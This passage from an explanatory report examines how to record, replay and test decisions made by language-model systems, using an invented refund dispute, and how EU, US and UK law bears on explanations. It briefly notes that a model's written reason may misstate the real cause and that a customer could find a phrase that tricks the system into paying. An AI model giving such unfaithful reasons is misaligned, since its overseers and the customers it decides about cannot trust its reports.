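The prototype also applied written rules, so the reason recorded for rejecting an option was the rule that had caused the rejection. In a refund system based on a language model, the same field would contain a sentence generated by the model, which may not give the actual cause. None of the six questions covers why one request failed when a similar one succeeded.

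### What it would cost to store activations

An investigator may want the activations from B's run as well as the text. Gemma 3 12B, the open model in the mortgage study, has 48 layers, and its main list of activations contains 3,840 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, storing that list for every layer takes

48 layers × 3,840 numbers × 2 bytes = 368,640 bytes per token

B's prompt and answer come to 2,000 tokens, which makes about 737 megabytes. The text itself takes roughly 8 kilobytes, at about four characters per token, and the seed adds a few bytes. The activations therefore need about 92,000 times as much space:

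| | One request | One million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Text and seed | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| Activations for the last token only | 0.37 MB | 369 GB |
| Activations for every token | 737 MB | 737 TB |

At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the activations from a million requests would cost about $14,700 a month, while storing the text would cost 16 cents. The activation estimate is low because it leaves out many intermediate numbers that the model computes within each layer.

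The retailer usually has little reason to store the activations, because it can recompute them from the complete text, including the model's answer. This requires the same weights but not the seed, since the answer is already fixed. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the weights take up about 24 gigabytes, no more than the activations for 33 requests.

Storing activations may make sense when tiny numerical differences matter, since a later run might not reproduce them exactly. Storing only the last token's activations would take less space, but it wouldn't let an investigator examine how the model had processed B's message earlier in the prompt.

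### Privacy, deletion and tampering

A complete record is also a detailed file on a customer. B's record contains the message, the purchase history and a summary of an old conversation, as well as three other customers' cases that the software showed to the model as precedents. The retailer therefore can't simply give the record to B's customer. If one of the other three asks the retailer to delete their data, deleting it changes the prompt, and nobody can then rerun B's request exactly.

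Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy rules and don't claim to have resolved it. They suggest several partial measures, such as recording less, restricting access and replacing sensitive details. Each makes an investigator's work harder. For example, if the software replaces names with placeholders, investigators can't use the record to test whether the customer's name affected the decision. Records are also a target for thieves, so they need protection.

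The retailer has a motive to alter records too, since it is the party that customers complain about. A common defence uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a document and that changes if anyone alters a single character. In a hash chain, each code depends on the current record and on the code before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes the policy version in B's record, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and records with digital signatures that outsiders can check.

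Even the highest level has gaps. If the retailer controls everything, it could change B's record, recalculate all the later codes and sign them again. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold a recent copy of the latest code. A signature also shows only that a record hasn't changed since the software signed it. If the software left out the precedents, the signature would protect an incomplete record.

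Deletion can also damage the chain, because an auditor can't check a code without the record it came from. Tallam suggests keeping mathematical proofs in place of the deleted records, or accepting a date before which nobody can verify the chain. A retailer could also delete the text of B's message and keep only its hash. If B's customer still had a copy, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was the same message. If no copy existed, the text would be lost.

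How long records should be kept depends on how long customers have to complain. To save space, some systems keep full records of only a sample of their routine decisions. This may be enough to monitor the system's overall quality, but a complaint about B requires the full record of A's approval. If the retailer kept one approval in 20, there would be a 95% chance that it had deleted that record.

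### What the designer didn't expect

A record has fields only for what its designer thought might matter, so it can miss the cause of a difference. When Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025, a retailer's record would have shown the right model name every time. Hardly anyone would have thought to add a field for the machine that handled each request, and the retailer's software may have had no way to identify it.

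Chernov's tests of the rule format in Brain API show how easily designers miss things. The first version could compare one field with one value, which was enough for only 3 of the 49 policies in a public Kubernetes library. Most real policies applied to every item in a collection, such as every program in a group. After changes, the format could express 28 of the 49. Chernov found the problem by testing policies other people had written, and notes that self-written scenarios would not have revealed it.

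The entry in a field for reasons may also be false. Suppose B's record reads "Refused because of three weeks' wear." The record proves that the model wrote this, and a hash chain proves that nobody changed it, but neither shows that wear affected the decision. The reason given for rejecting the dental hygienist's loan left out the grammatical errors, and storing that reason permanently would have made it look more official without correcting the omission.

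The retailer can avoid part of this problem by storing complete inputs rather than a list of factors. Nobody designing the refund system would have added a field for fluency, but the stored prompt still includes B's message. Years later, someone could edit that text to test whether the rough English, the punctuation or the mention of a child's birthday mattered. This is a strong reason to prioritize the exact prompt over every field that interprets it.

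The argument applies only to what reached the model as text, which excludes server conditions and random draws. The test also requires a working copy of the same model. Like MYCIN's rules, the inputs don't show why they have the effects they do. Even if an experiment proved that rough English lowered B's chances, the record of this one decision wouldn't show what in the model's training had caused that.

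Storing everything is also hard to reconcile with privacy rules, which generally require organisations to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Complete inputs are useful because they let investigators answer questions nobody has thought of yet, and that is hard to state as a purpose. A fixed retention period that covers complaints would probably be easier to defend than keeping every prompt indefinitely.

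### Deciding through named variables

Another option is to design the system so that fewer things can influence its decisions. The language model would read B's request and fill in a short form with the days since purchase, the type of fault and the number of earlier refunds. The system would then decide by applying a written rule to the form alone. Any difference between A's and B's outcomes would have to come from a difference in one of the fields, and anyone could recalculate the decision by hand.

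Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, proposes something similar for checking whether an agent may act. The system first works out which variables it needs for the action. Each variable v has an uncertainty U(v) between 0 and 1, and the system compares this with a threshold θ. There are three possible results:

- **Halt** if any required variable is missing or has U(v) > θ, or if the variables contradict one another.
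- **Execute** if the system knows all the required variables well enough and they satisfy the rules.
- **Deny** if it knows them well enough and they don't.

In Fernandez's example, a payment depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator, with an uncertainty threshold of θ = 0.2. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and everything else is in order, the payment goes ahead. If the payment exceeds the limit, the system denies it. If the uncertainty is 0.35, the system halts, looks for more information and tries again.

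Separating "halt" from "deny" would prevent one kind of unfair difference between A and B. If the shop's record of B's purchase reached the order database late, a system with only two outcomes might refuse the refund. Fernandez's system would wait, provided it treated the missing purchase as unknown rather than as proof that B never bought the headphones. The proposed record lists the required variables, how the system came to need each one, its uncertainty and the final result, so a complaints officer could see where the two cases diverged.

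However, the model still fills in the form. If it interprets rough English less accurately, it might enter "fault: unclear" for B and "fault: left side silent" for A. The customer's English would then affect the decision through a field with a neutral name. This still improves on an unexplained refusal, because an employee can compare the entry with the message and see that B described the fault clearly. The uncertainty values are another weak point. Fernandez's method takes them as given, but a language model that misreads a message may also assign low uncertainty to its reading.

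The retailer would also lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. A customer might explain that the headphones sat in a depot for two weeks before delivery, but if the form had no field for that, it would not affect the decision. The tetracycline rule had the same weakness. A doctor who knows about the stained teeth can decide that a dangerous infection matters more, while a program that contains only the age limit cannot. The retailer could send unusual requests to an employee, but then it would also have to record what the employee knew and did.

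## Can a past decision be run again and tested?

If the retailer kept complete records of A and B, it can replay both requests, meaning that it runs each past decision again from its record with the same inputs, model and settings. An investigator can do this in three ways:

| Kind of replay | What the investigator does | What it can show about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Runs B once with its original seed and expects identical text | Whether the record is complete enough to reproduce the refusal |
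| Repeated | Runs A and B many times with new seeds | Whether either was a close call, and whether A's chances were really better |
| Altered | Gives B one component of A's run, then runs it many times | Which component lowered B's chances |

An exact replay can check the record of a decision. If an outdated policy or a different model had affected B without appearing in the record, the replay would probably produce different text. But an exact replay doesn't explain a refusal. If an unlucky random draw decided B, the replay repeats the draw and the refusal.

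### Making a run repeatable

An exact replay can fail on an ordinary server even with a perfect record, because other customers' requests affect the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices.

In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a batch-invariant kernel always computes the sum of four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d), even when the server is busy and splitting the sum only creates extra work.

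Long texts need a similar rule. An ordinary kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 at one moment and into a different number of parts at another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so the kernel always splits this text into three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232.

The fixed order makes the server slower. In a test with 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better kernel for long texts took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

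SGLang, a program for running language models on an organisation's own servers, adopted these kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of 34%. They ran the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying size. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. They also made random sampling repeatable by generating each request's random numbers from its own seed. The retailer could therefore keep its temperature at 1 and still replay B exactly.

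SGLang's deterministic mode slows down every request on the server, including those that nobody will ever need to replay. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, propose a system that applies the guarantee only to requests that ask for it:

1. The model writes a few dozen tokens in the fast, ordinary way.
2. The system recomputes those tokens in a check that always has the same size, so the order of addition never changes.
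3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the result of the check, and discards the rest.
4. The model continues from there, and the user sees only checked tokens.

In one test, a server handled 11 requests at once, one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode and 415 in its deterministic mode, while LLM-42 produced 911.

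The advantage shrinks when every request needs the guarantee. Gond and colleagues tested only an 8-billion-parameter model, which recomputed at most 11% of its tokens even then. Zhao and colleagues, who developed a competing system, found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of tokens with another model of that size and 45% with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suspect that a tiny rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through. When all requests needed repeatable answers, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels.

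The retailer can't predict which refunds customers will dispute, so it would have to make all of its refund decisions repeatable, including approvals like A's. LLM-42 would suit a server that mostly does other work, such as writing product descriptions. On a server that only decides refunds, it might add more overhead than the kernels.

With either method, the retailer has to switch on the deterministic mode before the decision. If it does so only after B's customer complains, the replays will match one another but may not match the original decision.

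### Large models and hosted services

In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models and could split a model across at most two GPUs. Support had grown by late 2026. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts model among its examples, although the mode is still off by default. *Batch Invariance* describes the equivalent feature in vLLM, another widely used program. The feature is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, and it adds up results from several GPUs in a fixed order. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its next generation of models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal.

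*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from independent measurements of the existing deterministic modes. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, each run on four GPUs, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Those modes allow only one slow, safe kernel for each operation. The researchers' own system, also called Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few settings through which the batch could affect the choice of kernel. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes. The study also found that, without a deterministic mode, changing only the load on the server changed 33 answers on a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

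CoRun instead fills every batch to the same size with dummy requests. On three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. But it's inefficient on a quiet server, where most of the batch is padding. Zhao and colleagues checked it on just 32 prompts per model, with answers of up to eight tokens. Their proof also covers longer answers, so it matters more than the test for a refund decision of 400 tokens.

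All of these guarantees depend on the setup staying the same. CoRun's doesn't cover a change of hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs, and Detent's holds only while the settings it fixed stay the same. The retailer would have to record those settings and keep the old software, but it may not need to keep every old machine. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that give identical results however many GPUs share the model. *IsoMoE* (2026) mentions other work that gets identical results from different hardware, in one case by reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports a software update that left a model's results unchanged on an older type of GPU.

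A retailer that uses a hosted model controls none of this. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps them notice changes on OpenAI's side, but it promises only "mostly consistent" output. An exact replay may therefore fail if the fingerprint has changed, and could fail even if it hasn't. Repeated and altered replays are more practical because they require the same model but not identical arithmetic. Rounding usually shifts a probability by far less than the sampling error in 100 runs.

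### Replaying an agent

If the refund system is an agent, it takes input not only from the prompt but also from the order database, the search for past cases and the clock, and any of these may return something different today. Hydari and Iqbal list recorded tool outputs as one way to deal with this. When the model requests B's order during a replay, the software returns what the database returned at 14:07 on the original day. The software also has to block the agent's actions, or the replay might issue a real refund.

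With these precautions, an agent's run can be replayed exactly for the same reason a single answer can. Hydari and Iqbal argue that if two copies of a model have the same text so far, the same probabilities and the same random number, they produce the same next token, so their texts still match one step later. Reusing the recorded tool outputs in the replay extends this argument to the whole run.

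An altered replay may need responses that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent originally looked up B's order, searched for past cases and refused. When the investigator rewrites B's message in fluent English, the agent checks the warehouse system for a known defect in that batch of headphones. The investigator could query the warehouse system as it is today, query a dated copy if the retailer kept one, make up a plausible answer, or stop the run. Even a dated copy doesn't help if the agent asks the customer a new question.

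Stopping those runs and ignoring them would bias the result, because they are the runs in which the new wording changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose 40 of 100 runs stop for lack of a response and 30 of the other 60 end in approval. Ignoring the stopped runs gives an approval rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The investigator could instead keep the recorded steps and change the wording only in the final call, when the model has all its information and decides. This requires no new responses, but it misses any effect the wording had on the earlier steps.

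### Investigating A and B

In this invented investigation, the refund system makes a single call to an open model, which runs in deterministic mode on the retailer's own servers. Apart from details such as names and order numbers, the two records differ in four ways. The software showed the model two past refusals and one approval alongside B's request, but three approvals alongside A's. The retailer updated the model between the two decisions. B's message is in rougher English, and B's customer has had an earlier refund.

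The investigator first replays each request exactly, and both replays match the recorded text. If B's replay had not matched, the record would have been incomplete or wrong, and the later tests might have applied to a different decision.

Next, the investigator runs each request 100 times with new seeds. For a true approval rate p and n runs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 5 percentage points when p = 0.5 and n = 100. The system approves A 88 times and B 34 times. B was therefore a close call, but the gap of 54 points is about nine times its own standard error, so the two requests did not have the same chance of approval.

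If the system had approved A 60 times and B 55 times, the investigation could have ended here. The gap would have been 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 19, so chance would have been enough to explain the different outcomes, although 100 runs couldn't rule out a modest disadvantage for B. Running each request 1,250 times would reduce the standard error of the gap to 2 points. That needn't take long, since 1,000 short answers took less than a minute in the Thinking Machines test.

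To explain the gap, the investigator swaps one component at a time between the two cases, in both directions, and runs each version 100 times. For wording, each of the 100 runs uses a different rewrite of the message, so that the result doesn't depend on a single paraphrase.

| Component exchanged | Approvals of B with A's component | Approvals of A with B's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 88 |
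| Retrieved cases | 68 | 55 |
| Model version | 36 | 87 |
| Wording | 45 | 80 |
| Refund history | 39 | 83 |

The retrieved cases clearly matter. The measured effects of wording and refund history are too small to distinguish from sampling error, and the model update seems to have made no difference. With eight comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test by luck, so the investigator repeats the swap of retrieved cases with new seeds.

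With A's retrieved cases, B gets only 68 approvals, 20 fewer than A's 88. The investigator therefore tries those cases together with each of the other components. The system approves B 69 times when A's model version is added, 73 times with A's refund history, and 84 times with fluent wording, which is within sampling error of 88. Giving A both B's cases and rough wording lowers its approvals to 41, which is within sampling error of B's 34. The investigator can stop, because the cases and the wording together account for the gap as far as 100 runs can show.

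The evidence about wording is still weak. With A's cases in place, fluent wording added 16 points, with an interval from 4 to 28, but the investigator noticed this result because it was the largest of three. Running each version 1,000 times would narrow the interval to about 4 points on either side. The investigator would also need to test rewrites of B's message in rough English before blaming rough English in general.

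If no pair had eliminated the difference, the investigator would have tried three components at a time, and then details such as names and order numbers. The search has to end, because exchanging every recorded component of B's run for A's turns it into A's run.

A clear result for the retrieved cases doesn't prove that they caused this particular refusal. Suppose the system refuses B in 66 of 100 runs with B's cases and 32 of 100 with A's. If A's cases never make approval less likely, they would have prevented 34 of the 66 refusals, or about half. Rerunning B with its original seed and A's cases wouldn't show whether this refusal was one of them. Once the model writes a different word, the same random numbers apply to different text, so the result is little more than one extra run.

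The possible findings would allow the retailer to tell B's customer different things:

| Finding | What the retailer could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| The exact replay of B gives different text | We can't reproduce the decision, so we can't say with confidence why it differed from the other one. |
| A and B have similar approval rates | Your request was a close call. We found no reason for the different outcomes other than chance. |
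| The retrieved cases matter | Our software showed the system more past refusals with your request than with the other. This halved your chance of approval. |
| The model version matters | We changed the system between the two decisions, and the new version approves requests like yours less often. |
| The wording matters | The way your message was written lowered your chance of approval. |
| The refund history matters | Your earlier refund lowered your chance of approval. |

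In this example, the retailer could give the third answer now and add the fifth if the longer test confirms it. It couldn't say "we refused your request because of the past cases", because the system also refused B in a third of the runs that used A's cases. That explanation would be reasonable if swapping the cases had raised B's approvals from 2 to 98.

### Objections to replay

Rerunning and testing a past decision requires the model that made it. Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that when programmers depend on a vendor's AI assistant, the vendor can change the model or withdraw the service. Hatta also argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only way to audit one is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. For a refund decision, that check becomes impossible when the vendor retires the model.

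A newer model is a poor substitute because, as Yao and colleagues found, a close call for one model is often a clear case for another. The retailer could keep a copy of an open model, or ask a vendor to agree by contract to keep old versions running until customers can no longer complain. If it can do neither, it could run each request several times when first deciding it and store the results, but five runs would cost about five times as much as one and would still miss many close calls.

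Hosted services also hide conditions that a replay can't restore. A customer whose request Anthropic misrouted in 2025 would probably have reached a repaired server if they had repeated it a month later. If a retailer had done this with B and got 100 approvals, it would have learned that the refusal was abnormal but not what caused it.

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism itself. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they argue that giving a single fixed answer hides this uncertainty. They report that models that look reliable in one deterministic run often fail when someone rephrases the request, and that rare harmful outputs appear only over many runs. They would prefer stable probabilities, or at least the same outcome even if the wording varies.

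At temperature zero, a system that would otherwise approve B in 34 runs out of 100 might refuse it every time. If B's customer appealed the refusal and the retailer ran the request again, the second refusal would seem to confirm the first. Determinism also wouldn't make the system treat A and B alike. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 for any request that doesn't set its own, so two identical requests always get the same answer. But A and B are not identical. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism makes an exploit reliable. If a customer found a phrase that tricked the system into paying, anyone who sent the same message would get the same result.

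Part of this objection applies to temperature zero, not to repeatability. SGLang and CoRun both support repeatable sampling, so the retailer can sample at random, reproduce B's draw exactly, and rerun the case with 100 other seeds to estimate B's chances. The rest is correct, because a decision can be repeatable and still arbitrary.

But an investigator can detect an arbitrary decision if it is repeatable. Once an exact replay reproduces the original outcome, the investigator can change the seed, a phrase or a retrieved case, and any difference in the outcome must come from that change. Without repeatability, a mismatch could be due to ordinary rounding, an incomplete record, an unannounced change of model or tampering with the record, and the retailer could always blame rounding.

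## What explanation does the law entitle the affected person to?

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where the law treats a couple's property as shared. The entrepreneur also complained that a customer service agent couldn't tell him why the limits differed. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had been offered far better terms than his wife, too. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands', but this didn't explain why the limits had differed.

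The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, describes its investigation in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and they found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. They also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could name the factors it had used, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments, and none was unlawful.

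The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other just one. A mortgage in the husband's credit history and none in his wife's would meet Lipton's condition if it affected the limits. But the report doesn't show how much any such difference changed a particular couple's limits. The bank could have tested this by adding the husband's mortgage to the wife's application and rerunning its model, but the report describes no such test. The regression doesn't settle it either, because two groups can have similar average outcomes while one couple's limits differ for no good reason.

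The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. US law required lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not the amount or terms of credit they granted, so a woman with a low limit had no right to an explanation. Goldman Sachs also made customers wait six months before they could appeal a limit, a rule it dropped after the complaints. The bank could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, and the department thought more openness with customers would have reduced the confusion.

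These complaints arose because spouses can compare their credit limits at home. B's customer doesn't know that A exists.

### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

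In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

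The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not relieve the company of its duty to explain. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

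The words "actually applied" seem to rule out the common shortcut of asking a language model to write a plausible justification after the refusal. The retailer's letter may then describe a procedure that the system never followed. The model's original reasoning could also misdescribe that procedure. A letter citing three weeks of wear would be hard to defend if tests showed that wear had no effect on the decision.

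The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find a credit profile sufficiently explained if CK were told how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. She would then learn what would have changed her own outcome, which the swap tests on B also address, but not why someone else succeeded.

An explanation that follows the Court's suggestion could also miss the main cause. In the invented replay of B, the past cases shown to the model affected the approval rate far more than the wording or the earlier refund did. Those cases are data about other customers, so a retailer could follow the suggestion by varying only B's personal data and never mention them. B's customer could reply that looking up past cases is part of the procedure "actually applied", which seems right. It is less clear whether the retailer would have to reveal that two of the three past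 cases were refusals.

The judgment requires one comparison. If the operator had relied on a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. Both results concerned CK, so this doesn't establish a right to a comparison with another person.

It is uncertain whether any of this covers a refund. The small sum in CK's case suggests that B's customer wouldn't lose just because headphones are cheap, but being refused a phone contract may matter more to someone's life than being refused a refund. The retailer might also argue that an employee makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply if the employee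 almost always confirms the system's answer.

The rules may change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Can privacy or trade secrets block the comparison?

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive much more than the Court of Justice required. The expert said she should get her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have produced the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. If that list had included the data behind each score, CK could have looked for someone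 similar to her with a better score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say that CK had a right to such a list. It ruled that if the information due to her contained other people's data or trade secrets, the company had to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much she could see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

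So neither privacy nor trade secrecy automatically blocks a comparison. However, this procedure applies only to information the person has a right to receive, and the judgment doesn't establish that A's outcome is part of the logic applied to B. The retailer could argue that A's record contains nothing about how it used B's data. B's customer could answer that nobody can check a claimed rule, such as "we refuse customers who have had an earlier refund", without looking at other customers.

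The Austrian court had raised nearly this point when it asked whether CK should receive enough information to verify that the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to an explanation and to check that her personal data were correct, but didn't require the company to give her a way to test the explanation itself. B's customer can therefore check whether the retailer recorded the right number of earlier refunds, but that check won't show whether the number affected the decision.

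Explanations that compare two people raise a particular privacy problem. Under Lipton's condition, the retailer must cite something in B's history that A's history lacks, so the explanation reveals something about A. Telling B's customer that "the other customer had no earlier refund" is fairly harmless, but a lender's statement that "the other applicant had never missed a payment" is more sensitive. Removing the name may not help if the recipient can guess who the other person is.

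The retailer could avoid naming A by reporting how often it approves similar requests from customers with no earlier refund. It could also test an altered version of B, which reveals nothing about anyone else. Either might tell B's customer most of what they want to know, but neither explains A's approval. An authority could examine that approval directly by comparing the complete records of A and B, without telling either customer who the other was. The GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company and binds its staff to secrecy.

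### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

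These logs might not show why two cases were treated differently. Article 12 describes the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These articles don't expressly require a system that assesses loans to log the assembled prompt, the retrieved cases or the random seed. If a customer complains after seven months, the organisation may already have deleted the logs. These articles also don't give the affected person a right to see them.

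None of these logging duties applies yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain all three articles. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness are high-risk and covered by the delay.

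Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help someone whose loan application an employee refused based on a model's output. But it concerns the decision about that person and doesn't mention how the organisation treated anyone else. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

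The amendments didn't postpone Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 and that only the dates for particular duties moved. Formally, the right already applies, but there are two reasons to doubt that anyone can use it yet.

Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

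The transitional rule in Article 111(2) may be a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the date on which Chapter III applies, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If that date is December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, every such system now making decisions falls within the exemption. Read literally, the rule leaves Article 86 in force with no existing system to apply to. A court might reject this reading because it makes the article useless for more than a year, but the text supports it. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

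This uncertainty won't affect B's customer, because refunds for headphones aren't among the uses listed in Annex III.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

If the retailer offered store credit in the US and its system refused B's customer, that customer would have a firmer right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a written notice when a lender refuses credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the lender's two options, which are to state its specific reasons in the notice or to tell the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days.

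The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low (rule quoted in a bankers' forum thread, *Reg B adverse action*). It must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

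A notice could meet this standard without explaining why two similar applicants got different decisions. For the dental hygienist's loan, "low credit score" might have been an accurate principal reason, even though Gemma approved the version in flawless English with the same score. The rule requires reasons for one refusal, not a comparison with other applicants, so the lender can comply without revealing their private information or disclosing its formula.

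Regulation B's record-keeping rule may be more useful here than the AI Act's logs. Lenders must generally keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The rule covers approvals as well as refusals, so the lender would have to keep A's file too. Retrieved precedents might count as information used in the evaluation, but the argument is weaker for a model version or a random seed.

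The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it added that the standard checklist of reasons would often not be specific enough. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 circular. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the regulation itself requires it, but they no longer have the agency's official view of how this duty applies to AI.

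A later change has weakened comparisons between groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes liability for disparate impact, in which a neutral policy has unequal effects on protected groups. The New York investigators looked for this kind of discrimination in their regression. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A language model that penalises rough English but writes about credit scores would be unlikely to leave such evidence. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that several organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule.

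### The UK guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It sets out six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact.

The part on fairness addresses B's question more closely than any of the rules above. It suggests telling people how the system treated others similar to them, including whether the outcome was the same. An organisation could, for example, show whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have got the same decision. The comparison can use an invented person to avoid disclosing a real customer's data. The guidance also notes that explanations can raise concerns about commercial secrets and other people's personal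 data.

However, this is advice on good practice and creates no right to a comparison or a log. It also predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

### What B's customer could obtain

The answers for B depend on where the customer lives and whether the decision concerns a refund or credit:

| Rule | Does it cover B's refund? | Could it lead to a comparison with A? | Would the required records hold the cause? |
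|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Possibly | Perhaps, through an authority or court | Not necessarily, since these articles prescribe no log |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | It requires no records |
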